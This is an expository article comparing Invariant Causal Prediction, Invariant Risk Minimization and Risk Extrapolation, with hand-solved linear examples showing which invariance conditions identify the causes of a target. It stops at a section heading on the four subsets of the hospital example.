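# Invariant Causal Prediction and the weaker conditions used by Invariant Risk Minimization and Risk Extrapolation

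## Background: environments, causes and stable relationships

Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP), Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) and Risk Extrapolation (REx) are statistical methods for learning from data from several settings. Each looks for a relationship between some input variables and a target variable that stays the same across settings. ICP, the oldest and strictest of the three, comes from statistics and uses this stability to identify which variables cause the target. IRM and REx come from machine learning. They require less stability and use it to train predictors that should also work in settings where nobody has collected data yet.

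The usual practice of pooling all the data and fitting one predictor can go badly wrong. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a neural network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can reach a low error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. But suppose the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong in both countries, but its strength differs between them, which is a reason to distrust it. Shuffling the two collections together hides that difference. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this happened to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers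 under different conditions, and the people who prepared MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

Each country in this example is an environment (or "domain", as some authors call it), a setting that yields data with its own joint distribution of inputs and target. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives another example, an economic series divided into blocks of consecutive time points. He also distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger set in which the predictor will have to work, such as all the other countries, or economic conditions that have not arisen yet.

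A loss measures how far a prediction is from the true value, and a predictor's risk in an environment is its average loss there. If the loss is the squared error and the predictor is a weighted sum of the inputs, choosing the weights with the lowest risk is least-squares regression. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data from all environments and minimizes the average loss over the pool, ignoring which environment each data point came from.

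### An example small enough to solve by hand

A structural equation model is a list of equations, one for each variable, and each equation is a recipe for producing that variable from others plus random noise. The variables that appear in the target's equation are its direct causes, or parents. The whole equation, noise included, is the target's mechanism. Here is a model adapted from an example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, with a target Y, one cause X1 and one effect X2:

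X1 = noise of variance v

Y = X1 + noise of variance 1

X2 = Y + noise of variance s

The noise terms have mean zero and are independent of one another. Y might be the severity of an illness, X1 the dose of a toxin and X2 the result of a laboratory test whose precision depends on the hospital. In environment 1, v = 4 and s = 1, so the test is fairly precise. In environment 2, v = 1 and s = 4.

Take any predictor of the form aX1 + bX2. Substituting the equations into its error and taking the variance gives its risk:

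(1 − a − b)²v + (1 − b)² + b²s

When the two environments have equal weight, ERM minimizes this expression with v and s replaced by their averages, which are both 5/2. Choosing a = 1 − b removes the first term, and the remainder is smallest at b = 1/(1 + 5/2) = 2/7. ERM therefore predicts Y by 5/7 X1 + 2/7 X2, giving more than a quarter of the weight to X2, which is an effect of Y.

| Predictor | Risk in environment 1 (v = 4, s = 1) | Risk in environment 2 (v = 1, s = 4) | Risk in a new environment (v = 1, s = 100) |
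|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 5/7 X1 + 2/7 X2 | 29/49 ≈ 0.59 | 41/49 ≈ 0.84 | 425/49 ≈ 8.67 |
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best weights for that environment | 1/2 | 4/5 | 100/101 |

ERM does better than X1 alone on the training environments, with an average risk of 5/7 against 1, because the test reading carries information about the illness. But in a new hospital with a very poor test (s = 100), the ERM predictor has more than eight times the risk of X1 alone. Its risk is also more than four times that of always predicting zero, which is 2, the variance of Y in that environment.

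There was already a sign of this problem in the two training environments. Least squares on both variables gives weights of 1/2 and 1/2 in environment 1, but 4/5 on X1 and 1/5 on X2 in environment 2. Least squares on X1 alone gives a weight of 1 in both. Pooling the environments hides the difference in weights by averaging over it.

In the original example, X1 and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X2 keeps a variance of 1. The best predictor then relies much more on the effect, X2, giving it a weight of 10/11 in one environment and 20/21 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider an environment that sets X2 to a million, where the term 2/7 X2 alone would put the prediction out by about 286,000.

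The example violates the common assumption of covariate shift, which would rule out this kind of failure. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of the target given all the inputs stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) notes that many methods for predicting in new environments rely on this assumption. In the example, the expected value of Y given X1 and X2 is (sX1 + X2)/(1 + s), which changes whenever s does. The example does satisfy a different assumption, that the process producing Y stays fixed.

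### Why the target's mechanism survives

An intervention is a change to the mechanism of one or more variables. It can be drastic, such as fixing a variable at a chosen value (a "do-intervention"), or mild, such as rescaling or shifting the noise. Moving s from 4 to 100 is a mild intervention on X2. It changes the third equation but not the second, so predicting from X1 alone still has a risk of 1.

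The idea of a stable relationship is older than machine learning. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, illustrated it with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can measure a very accurate relationship between the pressure on the throttle and the top speed. This relationship is good enough for driving at a prescribed speed, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes, because it depends on all the parts at once. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, by contrast, describe what some parts do regardless of what happens in the others. Haavelmo said that such laws have a high degree of "autonomy", a term he credited to a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch.

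Haavelmo also put the point formally. A system can be written as several equations, one for each piece of the mechanism, and solved so that each dependent variable becomes a function of the variables given from outside. The solved equations describe the data just as well as the original ones. If one of the original equations is replaced, the others remain valid by definition, but in general the whole solved system changes. Haavelmo called a relation built by combining several equations "confluent". The regression of Y on X1 and X2 is confluent in this sense because its weights mix the equation for Y with the equation for X2.

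In causal graphs, the corresponding property is called "modularity". Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, state it as the condition that the distribution of each variable given its parents is the same whether or not someone intervenes on other variables. In their example, the season affects both rain and whether a lawn sprinkler is on, and the rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet. If somebody switches the sprinkler on by hand, the season no longer affects the sprinkler, but the probability of wet pavement given the rain and the state of the sprinkler stays the same.

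The distribution of a target Y given its direct causes depends only on Y's equation and the distribution of its noise, so interventions on other variables don't change it. Bühlmann calls this proof trivial. It assumes that the noise is independent of the direct causes, which can fail if a hidden variable influences both. It also requires conditioning on all the direct causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, warn that a set missing some direct causes, or with an indirect cause in place of a direct one, may not give a stable relationship.

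The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that modularity can fail and generally does. Economists have a related worry, which goes back to Robert Lucas in 1976, that a new policy may change the equation that was supposed to predict its effect. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, replies that this is a badly posed question rather than a defect of the model, and that the analyst has to include a policy's side effects in the description of the intervention.

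That reply is useful to someone who already has a model and knows what the policy changes, but less useful to someone who has data from ten hospitals and no idea how they differ. Still, these methods require much less than modularity in every equation. Peters and colleagues allow the environments to change any equation except the one for Y, and even the causal links among the other variables, as long as the distribution of Y given its direct causes stays the same. They think an analyst can often check that nothing intervened on Y. Cartwright's objection therefore matters here only if it applies to the equation for Y, in which case the methods' premise fails.

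### From economics to three methods

Bühlmann summarizes the older knowledge as an implication from causes to stability. ICP added the reverse inference, from observed stability to causes. Haavelmo held that determining which relations are autonomous takes factual knowledge and intuition, not just data, and he called it an art. He also saw the main obstacle to the reverse inference, which is that autonomy concerns possible changes, while a relation's persistence in the data depends on the changes that actually happened.

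Stability across a few environments is evidence about causes only to the extent that the environments differ in ways that would change a non-causal relation. In the example, if s had been 1 in both environments and only v had varied, least squares on X1 and X2 would have given weights of 1/2 and 1/2 and a risk of 1/2 in both. The relation would have looked stable, but its risk would have risen to 25.25 in the hospital with s = 100.

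Peters and colleagues circulated ICP in a 2015 preprint, *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, and presented it to the Royal Statistical Society in May 2016. ICP tests sets of variables and keeps a set if the whole distribution of the target given that set appears to be the same in every environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRM in 2019 and criticized ICP on three grounds. They said it assumes meaningful causal relations among the observed variables, which is a poor fit when the variables are pixels. They also said it handles only linear models, although Bühlmann had already pointed to software for a nonlinear version in 2018, and that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. IRM instead learns a representation, which is a function of the inputs, and requires only that one predictor built on it be the best one in every environment.

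Krueger and colleagues proposed REx in 2020. It requires only that the predictor's risk be the same in every environment. They say one of its advantages over ICP is that it works with deep networks.

### Finding causes and predicting well are different aims

ICP is a method for finding the direct causes of a target variable. If the environments don't change the target's mechanism and the statistical tests are valid, the probability that ICP selects any variable that is not a direct cause is at most a level the user picks, such as 5%. This guarantee is useful for choosing interventions. Bühlmann describes a study of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* that used measurements of 21,326 genes in undisturbed plants to predict how knocking out a single gene would change the time to flowering. A gene whose activity merely follows from flowering time might predict it very well, but knocking out that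 gene would not change when the plant flowers.

When the task is to recognize cows in images, the aim is low risk in environments outside the training data, rather than knowing the effects of intervening on pixels. Krueger and colleagues write that their "goal is OOD [out-of-distribution] generalization, not causal inference", and they say IRM shares this goal with REx. They add that a stable predictor can sometimes make good use of non-causal relationships, but that deciding which interventions to perform requires a truly causal model. Arjovsky and colleagues are less clear about their aim, since they describe what IRM estimates as causal predictors and treat good performance in new environments as the benefit.

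The two aims coincide in one extreme case. Bühlmann shows that in a linear model the causal weights have the smallest worst-case risk if the worst case is taken over every environment that leaves the target's mechanism unchanged. The risk formula for the example illustrates this. If v can be arbitrarily large, the risk is bounded only if a + b = 1, and if s can be arbitrarily large, it is bounded only if b = 0. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both conditions.

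Most new environments are less extreme than that. The ERM predictor has a lower risk than X1 alone whenever s is below 6, a range that includes both training environments and extends some way beyond them. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler and colleagues (2018) criticise exact invariance in general as too conservative, because it reduces accuracy on data that are undisturbed or only moderately disturbed. Someone who only wants predictions, and has good grounds to expect s to stay below 6, is better off keeping the test reading in. But if a doctor altered the test reading by hand, the illness would not change, so the weight of 2/7 gives a wrong answer about the effect of that intervention at every value of s.

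## Deciding what must stay the same: the conditions compared

In the hospital example, predicting the illness Y from the toxin dose X1 alone gives the same best weight on X1 (1), the same risk (1) and the same distribution of prediction errors in both environments. ICP, IRM and REx differ in which of these three they require to be the same. A strict condition may exclude the direct causes of Y if something about Y changes between environments, while a loose one may accept predictors that rely on an effect of Y.

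### The conditions one by one

A set S of input variables satisfies full invariance if, for every value x, the distribution of Y given that the variables in S equal x is the same in all environments where x can occur. If one hospital saw only doses below 5 and the other only doses above 5, X1 would satisfy full invariance automatically, so we would learn nothing from the condition holding.

Peters and colleagues prove that full invariance holds exactly when there is a function g such that Y = g(X_S, noise) in every environment. Here X_S stands for the variables in S, and the noise is independent of them and has the same distribution in every environment. Such an equation produces the same conditional distribution of Y given X_S in every environment. For the converse, the noise can be uniform between 0 and 1, and g(x, u) can be the value below which Y falls with probability u when X_S = x.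 This g reproduces any conditional distribution, so full invariance does not restrict the shape of the relationship between X_S and Y.

They also plot the activity of the yeast gene YMR321C in undisturbed cells and in cells where experimenters had deleted some other gene. Its activity varies clearly more in the cells with deletions, so the empty set fails as an explanation of it. But given the activity of the gene YPL273W, the distribution of YMR321C's activity does not differ significantly between the two groups, so the set containing only YPL273W passes, at least approximately.

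Most of the 2016 Invariant Causal Prediction paper uses a linear version of the condition. A single vector of coefficients β, with zeros outside S, must satisfy Y = μ + Xβ + ε in every environment, where μ is a constant and ε is noise. The noise must be independent of the variables in S and have the same distribution in every environment.

The tests they then construct check a weaker condition. They regress Y on the variables in S by least squares, separately in each environment, and test whether the coefficients and the variance of the residuals (the prediction errors) are the same in every environment (equation 16 in their paper). The tests don't check whether the rest of the residuals' distribution stays the same or whether the residuals are independent of the inputs.

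For IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues require a single predictor w that, applied to a representation Φ, has the lowest possible risk in every environment. Under squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities), the best prediction is the conditional mean. If w can be any function, the condition therefore requires the mean of Y given Φ = h to be the same in every environment, for each h that occurs in all of them.

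REx requires a single finished predictor to have the same risk in every environment. A bad predictor can meet this condition. In the hospital example, X1 + 10X2 has a risk of 581 in both environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* therefore defines the ideal solution as the predictor with the lowest risk among those with exactly equal risks across environments.

| Condition | What it applies to | What must be the same in every environment |
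|---|---|---|
| Full invariance | A set of variables | The whole distribution of Y given the set |
| ICP's linear condition | A set of variables | The coefficients and the distribution of the noise, which must be independent of the set |
| ICP's tested condition | A set of variables | The least-squares coefficients and the residual variance |
| Shared optimal predictor (IRM) | A representation | The best predictor built on it |
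| Equal risks (REx) | A predictor | Its average loss |

Full invariance can also be defined for a representation. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, call a feature h(X) invariant if the distribution of Y given h(X) does not depend on the environment. Selecting a set of variables is the special case in which h keeps those variables and sets the rest to zero.

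### ICP's tested condition is IRM's plus REx's

In the linear case, the tested condition combines the two later ones. If no variable in a set S is an exact linear combination of the others, least squares has a single solution in each environment. If that solution is the same vector β everywhere, β is the best linear predictor on S in every environment. This is IRM's condition, with the variables in S as the representation and w restricted to linear functions. Conversely, if one linear predictor is optimal in every environment, it must be the least-squares solution in each, so the coefficients agree.

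Under squared error, the least-squares predictor's risk is its residual variance. If every environment has the same β and the same residual variance, then β has the same risk in every environment, which is REx's condition.

That last step requires the coefficients to agree. If they differ, the residual variances belong to a different predictor in each environment, whereas REx evaluates the same predictor in all of them. In the hospital example, regressing on the test reading X2 alone gives a least-squares weight of 5/6 in environment 1 and 1/3 in environment 2, with residual variances of 5/6 and 4/3, so X2 fails both parts of ICP's tested condition. Yet the predictor X2/2 has a risk of 3/2 in both environments, so it satisfies REx's condition.

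*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contrasts its condition of equal risks with ICP's requirement that the whole distribution of the residuals be the same across environments. This is accurate for ICP's linear condition. However, the condition ICP tests compares only the variance of the residuals, and it goes beyond equal risks only by also comparing coefficients.

### What follows from what

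ICP's linear condition implies full invariance, because Y given X_S = x is then a fixed number plus noise with a fixed distribution. The reverse fails when the relationship is curved. Suppose the toxin acts through its square, so that Y = X1² + noise of variance 1, and the dose is Gaussian with variance 4 in the first environment and 1 in the second. Y's equation is the same in both environments, so X1 satisfies full invariance. But the best-fitting straight line in each environment is flat, at a height of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The residual variances also differ, at 33 and 3, so X1 fails both of ICP's linear criteria even though it is the true cause.

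The linear condition also implies the tested condition. Noise that is independent of X_S is uncorrelated with it, so β is the least-squares solution in every environment, and the residual variance is the noise variance.

Peters and colleagues give an example showing that the tested condition is weaker than the full one. Let Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are both standard Gaussian in environment 1. Environment 2 multiplies X by a random factor A whose square averages 1. For example, A could be 0 half the time and √2 the other half. The variance of X is still 1 and the variance of Y is still 2, so the empty set passes the tested condition. But Y is now a mixture of two Gaussians with variances 1 and 3, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with variance 2. The full condition rejects the empty set because of this difference and so identifies X as a cause, which the tested condition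 does not.

If the variables in S and Y are jointly Gaussian in every environment, the tested condition implies the linear condition, and therefore full invariance. This is because Gaussian residuals that are uncorrelated with the variables in S are also independent of them, and the mean and variance of the residuals determine their whole distribution.

Full invariance implies IRM's condition, a shared optimal predictor, as long as w can be any function. The best prediction at x depends only on the distribution of Y given x, which is the same in every environment. If the noise is also additive, meaning Y = g(X_S) + noise, the shared predictor is g and its risk in every environment is the variance of the noise, so REx's condition of equal risks also holds.

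Without additive noise, the right predictor can have different risks in different environments. Suppose Y and x each take the values 0 and 1, and Y = 1 has probability 0.9 when x = 1 and 0.5 when x = 0. These probabilities are the same in every environment, so x satisfies full invariance. In environment 1, x = 1 in 80% of cases, and the best classifier errs in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 18% of them. In environment 2, the harder case x = 0 is more common, with x = 1 in only 20% of cases, and the same classifier errs in 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 42%.

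Requiring equal risks would select a predictor that ignores x here. Each environment's risk is a weighted average of the loss at x = 1 and the loss at x = 0, and the two environments use different weights, so the risks are equal only if the loss is the same at both values of x. Under squared error, the lowest possible loss at x = 0 is 0.25. To match it, the predictor has to predict 0.5 at x = 1 too, even though a lower loss is possible there.

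*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* warns that the method can force equally bad predictions everywhere. The paper also proves that equal risks recover the target's mechanism, but its proofs rule out this problem by assuming that the lowest achievable loss is the same at every input, which the paper calls homoskedasticity.

Neither IRM's condition nor REx's implies the other. The predictor in the binary example satisfies only IRM's condition, because it is optimal in both environments but has unequal risks. In the hospital example, X2/2 satisfies only REx's condition, because it has equal risks but is optimal in neither environment.

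### How much IRM's condition loses by comparing only means

When the target is binary, comparing means is equivalent to comparing full distributions, because the mean of a 0/1 variable is the probability that it equals 1, and that probability determines the distribution. Requiring a single unrestricted predictor to be optimal in every environment is therefore equivalent to requiring full invariance, on the values that occur in every environment. The same holds for more than two classes when the predictor outputs a probability for each class and the loss is cross-entropy. Koyama and Yamaguchi note that their approach, which starts from full invariance, agrees with IRM's general formulation when Y is categorical.

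The choice of loss matters, though. If the risk is the plain error rate, the best classifier depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half. If the probability is 0.9 in one environment and 0.6 in another, the optimal classifier is the same in both, even though the relationship has changed.

The conditions differ most in regression, where the mean does not determine the spread around it. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original example, the noise in Y has a different variance in each environment. The best weight on X1 is 1 in both environments, so X1 has a shared optimal predictor, but its residuals have different variances, which violates full invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that matching residual distributions is unsuitable for such data. They allow environments to change the noise in Y, as long as the mean of Y given its direct causes stays the same and its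 variance stays within a finite range. Koyama and Yamaguchi take the stricter view. They left two regression problems out of their experiments because the distribution of Y given the supposedly invariant inputs varied between environments.

All of this assumes that w can be any function, but practical versions of IRM restrict it to linear functions. Neither condition implies the other. The example with the squared dose meets only the unrestricted condition, because the function x² is optimal in both environments but no straight line is. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a representation that meets the linear condition but can fail the unrestricted one. It turns every input into zero. A linear function of zero is zero whatever its weight, so every weight is optimal in every environment, even if the mean of Y varies between them.

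*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) shows how the restriction on w can weaken invariance. Let o be the predictor's output. Under squared error, the unrestricted condition requires the mean of Y given o to equal o, for every value of o and in every environment. The conditional means must therefore agree across environments. When w can only rescale the output, the condition requires only that the average of o times Y equal the average of o² in each environment. Both averages can change from one environment to another and still equal each other. Huh and Baidya call this a fundamental design flaw of IRM.

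### The hospital example, solved for each condition

The hospital example is simple enough that we can find every linear predictor aX1 + bX2 that satisfies IRM's condition or REx's. The dose has variance v and the test noise has variance s, with v = 4 and s = 1 in environment 1 and v = 1 and s = 4 in environment 2. To shorten the formulas, we write c = a + b, which is the total weight on X1 after we substitute in the equations for Y and X2.

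For IRM, treat the predictor's output as a one-dimensional representation and require that multiplying it by a fixed number other than 1 never lowers the risk. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors, this scalar check is equivalent to the existence of some linear representation with a shared optimal linear predictor. Setting the average of o² equal to the average of oY gives

c(1 − c)v + b − b²(1 + s) = 0

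In the two environments this becomes

4c(1 − c) + b − 2b² = 0

c(1 − c) + b − 5b² = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives c(1 − c) = −b². Substituting this into either equation gives b − 6b² = 0, so b is 0 or 1/6. If b = 0, then c is 0 or 1, which gives the zero predictor and the predictor that uses X1 alone. If b = 1/6, then c² − c = 1/36, so c is about 1.027 or −0.027, and the weights (a, b) are about (0.860, 0.167) or (−0.194, 0.167).

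So four predictors satisfy IRM's condition, and X1 alone does not have the lowest training risk among them. Its risk is 1 in both training environments, while the predictor 0.860 X1 + 0.167 X2 has risks of about 0.725 and 0.806. Choosing the predictor with the lowest risk among the four therefore selects one that uses X2, the test reading.

Huh and Baidya find the same pattern in their own minimal regression problem, which has one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. Each environment's equation traces an ellipse in the plane of weights, and the ellipses cross at four points: the invariant predictor, the zero predictor and two non-invariant predictors. One of the non-invariant predictors has a lower training loss than the invariant one.

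In the hospital example, the predictor 0.860 X1 + 0.167 X2 satisfies IRM's full definition, not just the version restricted to linear w, at least if the noise is Gaussian. The mean of Y given o is then a linear function of o, so no other function of o could do better than o itself. The spread of Y around the prediction differs between the environments, which would reveal that the predictor is not invariant, but IRM does not compare spreads.

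REx requires the risk to be equal in the two environments. The risk is (1 − c)²v + (1 − b)² + b²s, and the difference between the environments is 3(1 − c)² − 3b². This difference is zero when 1 − c equals b or −b, which gives two lines of predictors: those with a = 1 − 2b, and those with a = 1 and any b. On both lines the risk is 5b² + (1 − b)², which is lowest at b = 1/6. Two predictors therefore share the lowest equal risk, with weights (2/3, 1/6) and (1, 1/6). Each has a risk of 5/6, about 0.833, in both environments.

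Here too the condition admits X1 alone, but a different predictor has the lowest risk. How do these predictors perform in the hospital with the very poor test (v = 1, s = 100)?

| Weights on X1 and X2 | Shared optimal predictor | Equal risks | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Risk at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.860, 0.167) | Yes | No | 0.725 | 0.806 | 3.47 |
| (2/3, 1/6) | No | Yes | 0.833 | 0.833 | 3.50 |
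| (1, 0) | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both predictors that use X2 do worse in the new hospital than always predicting zero, which has a risk of 2. They still do better than ERM, whose risk there was 8.67, because they put a weight of 1/6 on the test reading instead of 2/7. With v = 1, the equal-risk predictor beats X1 alone until s reaches 10, and the ERM predictor only until s reaches 6, but neither identifies the cause.

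Imposing both conditions removes the problem. Of the four predictors that satisfy IRM's condition, the zero predictor has risks of 5 and 2, and the two with b = 1/6 also have unequal risks, so only the predictor that uses X1 alone remains.

A third hospital would usually help, but more data from the same two would not, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data. At the wrong solutions, IRM's equation in a new environment becomes b = b²(1 + v + s), and with b = 1/6 it holds only if v + s = 5. The risk of the predictors (2/3, 1/6) and (1, 1/6) also stays at 5/6 only if v + s = 5. A third environment with v = 1 and s = 1 therefore rules out all of them. X1 alone is then the only predictor with equal risks, and only X1 alone and the zero predictor satisfy IRM's condition. A third environment with v and s both equal to 5/2 would add nothing to either condition. Either condition alone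 thus needs a suitable third environment to give the result that both together give with two.

### Weaker conditions hold more often and identify less

It would be wrong to conclude that the strict condition is always preferable. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the example, X1 and the noise in Y share a variance V, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and s stays at 1. IRM's condition is then

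V(c² − c + b² − b) + b² = 0

For this to hold at both 10 and 20, b must be 0 and c must be 0 or 1. Only the zero predictor and X1 alone satisfy the condition. X1 alone has the lower risk, so IRM's condition identifies the cause.

The risk is V[(1 − c)² + (1 − b)²] + b², which is the same at both values of V only if b = c = 1, and therefore a = 0. So the only linear predictor with equal risks is X2 itself. Its error is the noise in the test reading, which has a variance of 1 in both environments. REx's condition therefore selects a predictor that uses only the effect and ignores the cause. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that REx performs poorly and IRM succeeds when the inherent noise in Y varies between environments.

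| Condition on aX1 + bX2 | Hospital example: noise in Y fixed | Arjovsky and colleagues' example: noise in Y changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared optimal predictor, then lowest risk | 0.860 X1 + 0.167 X2 | X1 |
| Equal risks, then lowest risk | 2/3 X1 + 1/6 X2, tied with X1 + 1/6 X2 | X2 |
| Both conditions | X1 | Nothing qualifies |

With unlimited data, no set of predictors satisfies the condition ICP tests when the noise in Y changes in this way. ICP therefore fails to give an answer, though this is arguably better than answering X2.

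If every candidate that satisfies a strict condition also satisfies a weaker one, the direct causes of Y satisfy the weaker condition in at least as many situations, including some where the noise in Y varies. But at least as many other candidates satisfy it too.

ICP reports the intersection of the accepted sets, meaning the variables that appear in every one of them. If the set of direct causes is accepted, the intersection can contain only direct causes. Weakening the condition can only add accepted sets, and each added set can only remove variables from the intersection. A weaker condition therefore makes it easier for the set of direct causes to be accepted, but ICP may then identify fewer of those causes, or none.

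The hospital example has four possible sets. If we require only equal least-squares coefficients, which is IRM's half of the tested condition, {X1} and the empty set pass. The empty set passes because its best prediction is the mean of Y, which is zero in both environments. The two sets share no variable, so their intersection is empty. If we require only that some predictor on the set has equal risks, {X1}, {X2} and {X1, X2} pass, and their intersection is also empty. {X2} passes because the predictor X2/2 has equal risks in both environments. The tested condition requires the same predictor to have equal coefficients and equal risks. Only {X1} passes, so X1 is identified as a cause.

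Peters and colleagues make such a trade themselves when a hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The noise is then no longer independent of the direct causes, so ICP's linear condition can fail even for the right set. They propose dropping the independence requirement and requiring only that, for some coefficient vector β, Y − Xβ has the same distribution in every environment. For Gaussian variables with mean zero, this is the equal-risks condition under squared error. In the hospital example, which has no hidden variable, adopting this weaker condition as a precaution would mean losing the whole answer.

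Adding environments has the opposite effect to weakening the condition. A set of predictors must stay invariant across all environments, so a new environment can only rule sets out, and the intersection of the accepted sets can only grow or stay the same. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so even the empty set passes. The intersection is then empty, and ICP makes no causal claim.

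### Subsets or representations, intersection or lowest risk

The methods also differ in what they search over. ICP searches over subsets of the recorded variables, which works only if the direct causes are among them. Suppose the hospital's database contains only the sum and difference of X1 and X2. The sum alone has least-squares weights of 1/2 and 1/3 in the two environments, and the difference alone has weights of −1/2 and −1/5. Using both is equivalent to using X1 and X2 together, which fails as before. The empty set also fails, so ICP accepts no subset. A linear representation can still recover X1 as half the sum of the two recorded variables.

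Koyama and Yamaguchi likewise search over features of an image rather than subsets of its pixels. The drawback of searching over representations is that there are many more candidates. If the search in the hospital example had covered only the four subsets, the lowest-risk subset satisfying IRM's condition would have been {X1}. The predictor 0.860 X1 + 0.167 X2 was a candidate only because the search could mix the two variables in any proportion before applying the condition.

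The remaining difference is how the methods handle several candidates that pass their invariance conditions. ICP takes the intersection of the sets of variables that pass, so it needs only that the set of direct causes is one of them. IRM and REx choose the passing candidate with the lowest training risk. Some such rule is hard to avoid with learned representations, because two functions of the same pixels have no named variables to intersect. Choosing by risk always produces a usable predictor, whereas an intersection can be empty. But the choice is right only if no wrong candidate that passes has a lower risk, and effects of Y often predict Y very well.

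Koyama and Yamaguchi also choose the most informative feature, but they require full invariance rather than a weaker condition. They prove that a predictor based on the invariant feature with the most information about Y has the best worst-case risk under two assumptions. The first is that all the invariant features are functions of one of them. The second is that for every environment the predictor has to handle, there is a modified version, also among those it has to handle, in which the rest of the input adds no information about Y once that feature is known.

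Their illustration is a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could recreate the wind and light in a studio and shoot the same dog in front of a green screen, where the background doesn't help identify the animal. If the predictor must work on such pictures, the best one is the invariant predictor, which relies only on the animal's appearance. It is no longer the best if every picture shows an animal in its natural habitat, because the background is then useful too.

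## Running Invariant Causal Prediction

ICP needs a target Y, a list of candidate variables and data sorted into environments. The analyst chooses the environments and a significance level α, such as 5%. ICP returns the intersection of the accepted sets and a confidence interval for each variable's coefficient. Each interval is the union of that coefficient's intervals from the accepted sets.

### Choosing the environments

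Environments can be hospitals, periods of time, experiments on a known variable, or batches of experiments whose exact effects are unknown, as long as the mechanism of Y is the same in all of them.

An analyst with a single data set can also split it according to a variable U. Peters and colleagues show that this is valid as long as Y does not affect U, directly or through other variables (in a causal graph, U must not be a descendant of Y). Once we know the direct causes of Y, U gives no further information about Y, so the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same for every value of U. A variable whose value was settled before Y occurred meets this requirement.

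The hospital example shows what happens if the analyst gets this wrong. Here the analyst uses only the first hospital, with Gaussian noise, and splits its patients by whether the test reading X2 is above or below zero. Among patients with a toxin dose X1 of zero, the average illness is 0.56 in the half with high readings and −0.56 in the other half, so {X1} fails. The empty set also fails, because the average illness differs between the halves. But {X2} and {X1, X2} both pass, because a patient's exact reading already determines which half the patient is in. The intersection is {X2}, so ICP returns an effect of the illness as its cause, and data from more patients would not correct the error.

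If the analyst splits the same patients by whether the dose is above or below zero, the same reasoning gives {X1}, which is correct. In both cases ICP returns the variable that defined the split. The analyst can't tell from the data which split was legitimate, and has to know from another source that the dose came before the illness. Peters and colleagues expect the method to have more power when U is not one of the direct causes.

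A random split is always legitimate but useless, because both halves have the same distribution.

An analyst may suspect that a few environments changed Y's mechanism, but not know which ones. Peters and colleagues suggest choosing a maximum number V of such environments and accepting a set if it is invariant across some selection that leaves out at most V of them. With ten environments and V = 2, there are 56 selections to try for each set. This protects the true set from rejection, but it also gives wrong sets more chances to pass.

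### Two ways to test a set

Peters and colleagues propose two tests, both for linear models. Method I predicts each environment from the others. It fits a least-squares regression of Y on the variables in S using all environments except one, then uses the fit to predict Y in the environment it left out. If S is invariant, the prediction errors there should be about as large as the residuals in the data used for the fit. The test statistic, due to the economist Gregory Chow in 1960, is

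F = DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (nσ²)

Here D is the vector of the n prediction errors and σ² is the residual variance estimated from the other environments. The matrix Σ accounts for both the noise in the new observations and the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. If S is invariant and the noise is Gaussian, this statistic has an F distribution with n and m − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of observations in the fit and |S| is the number of variables in S.

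Method I tests each set once per environment, leaving that environment out each time, so a truly invariant set could be rejected by chance in any of several tests. To account for this, it applies a Bonferroni correction, dividing α by the number of environments. With two environments and α = 5%, it rejects a set if either p-value is below 2.5%.

Method II fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals across environments. A t-test checks whether the residuals' mean in each environment equals their mean in the rest of the data, and an F-test does the same for their variance. Method II corrects both tests for the number of environments, then doubles the smaller of the two p-values to account for testing both the mean and the variance.

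Method I is the more careful test because it allows for uncertainty in the coefficients, which Method II ignores. However, Method I has to invert a matrix with a row for every observation in the environment it left out. This is slow for large samples, so Peters and colleagues suggest using a random subsample of a few hundred observations. They also say Method I is hard to extend to classification and nonlinear models. Method II is faster and easier to extend. For a yes/no target, for example, it can fit a logistic regression and compare the mean residuals.

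Both methods treat a change in residual variance as evidence against a set. Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton objected to this in the discussion printed with the journal version of Peters and colleagues' paper. They argued that in many applications only the mean of Y given the inputs needs to stay the same, and pointed out that widely used versions of Chow's test allow for unequal variances.

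### The four subsets of the hospital example

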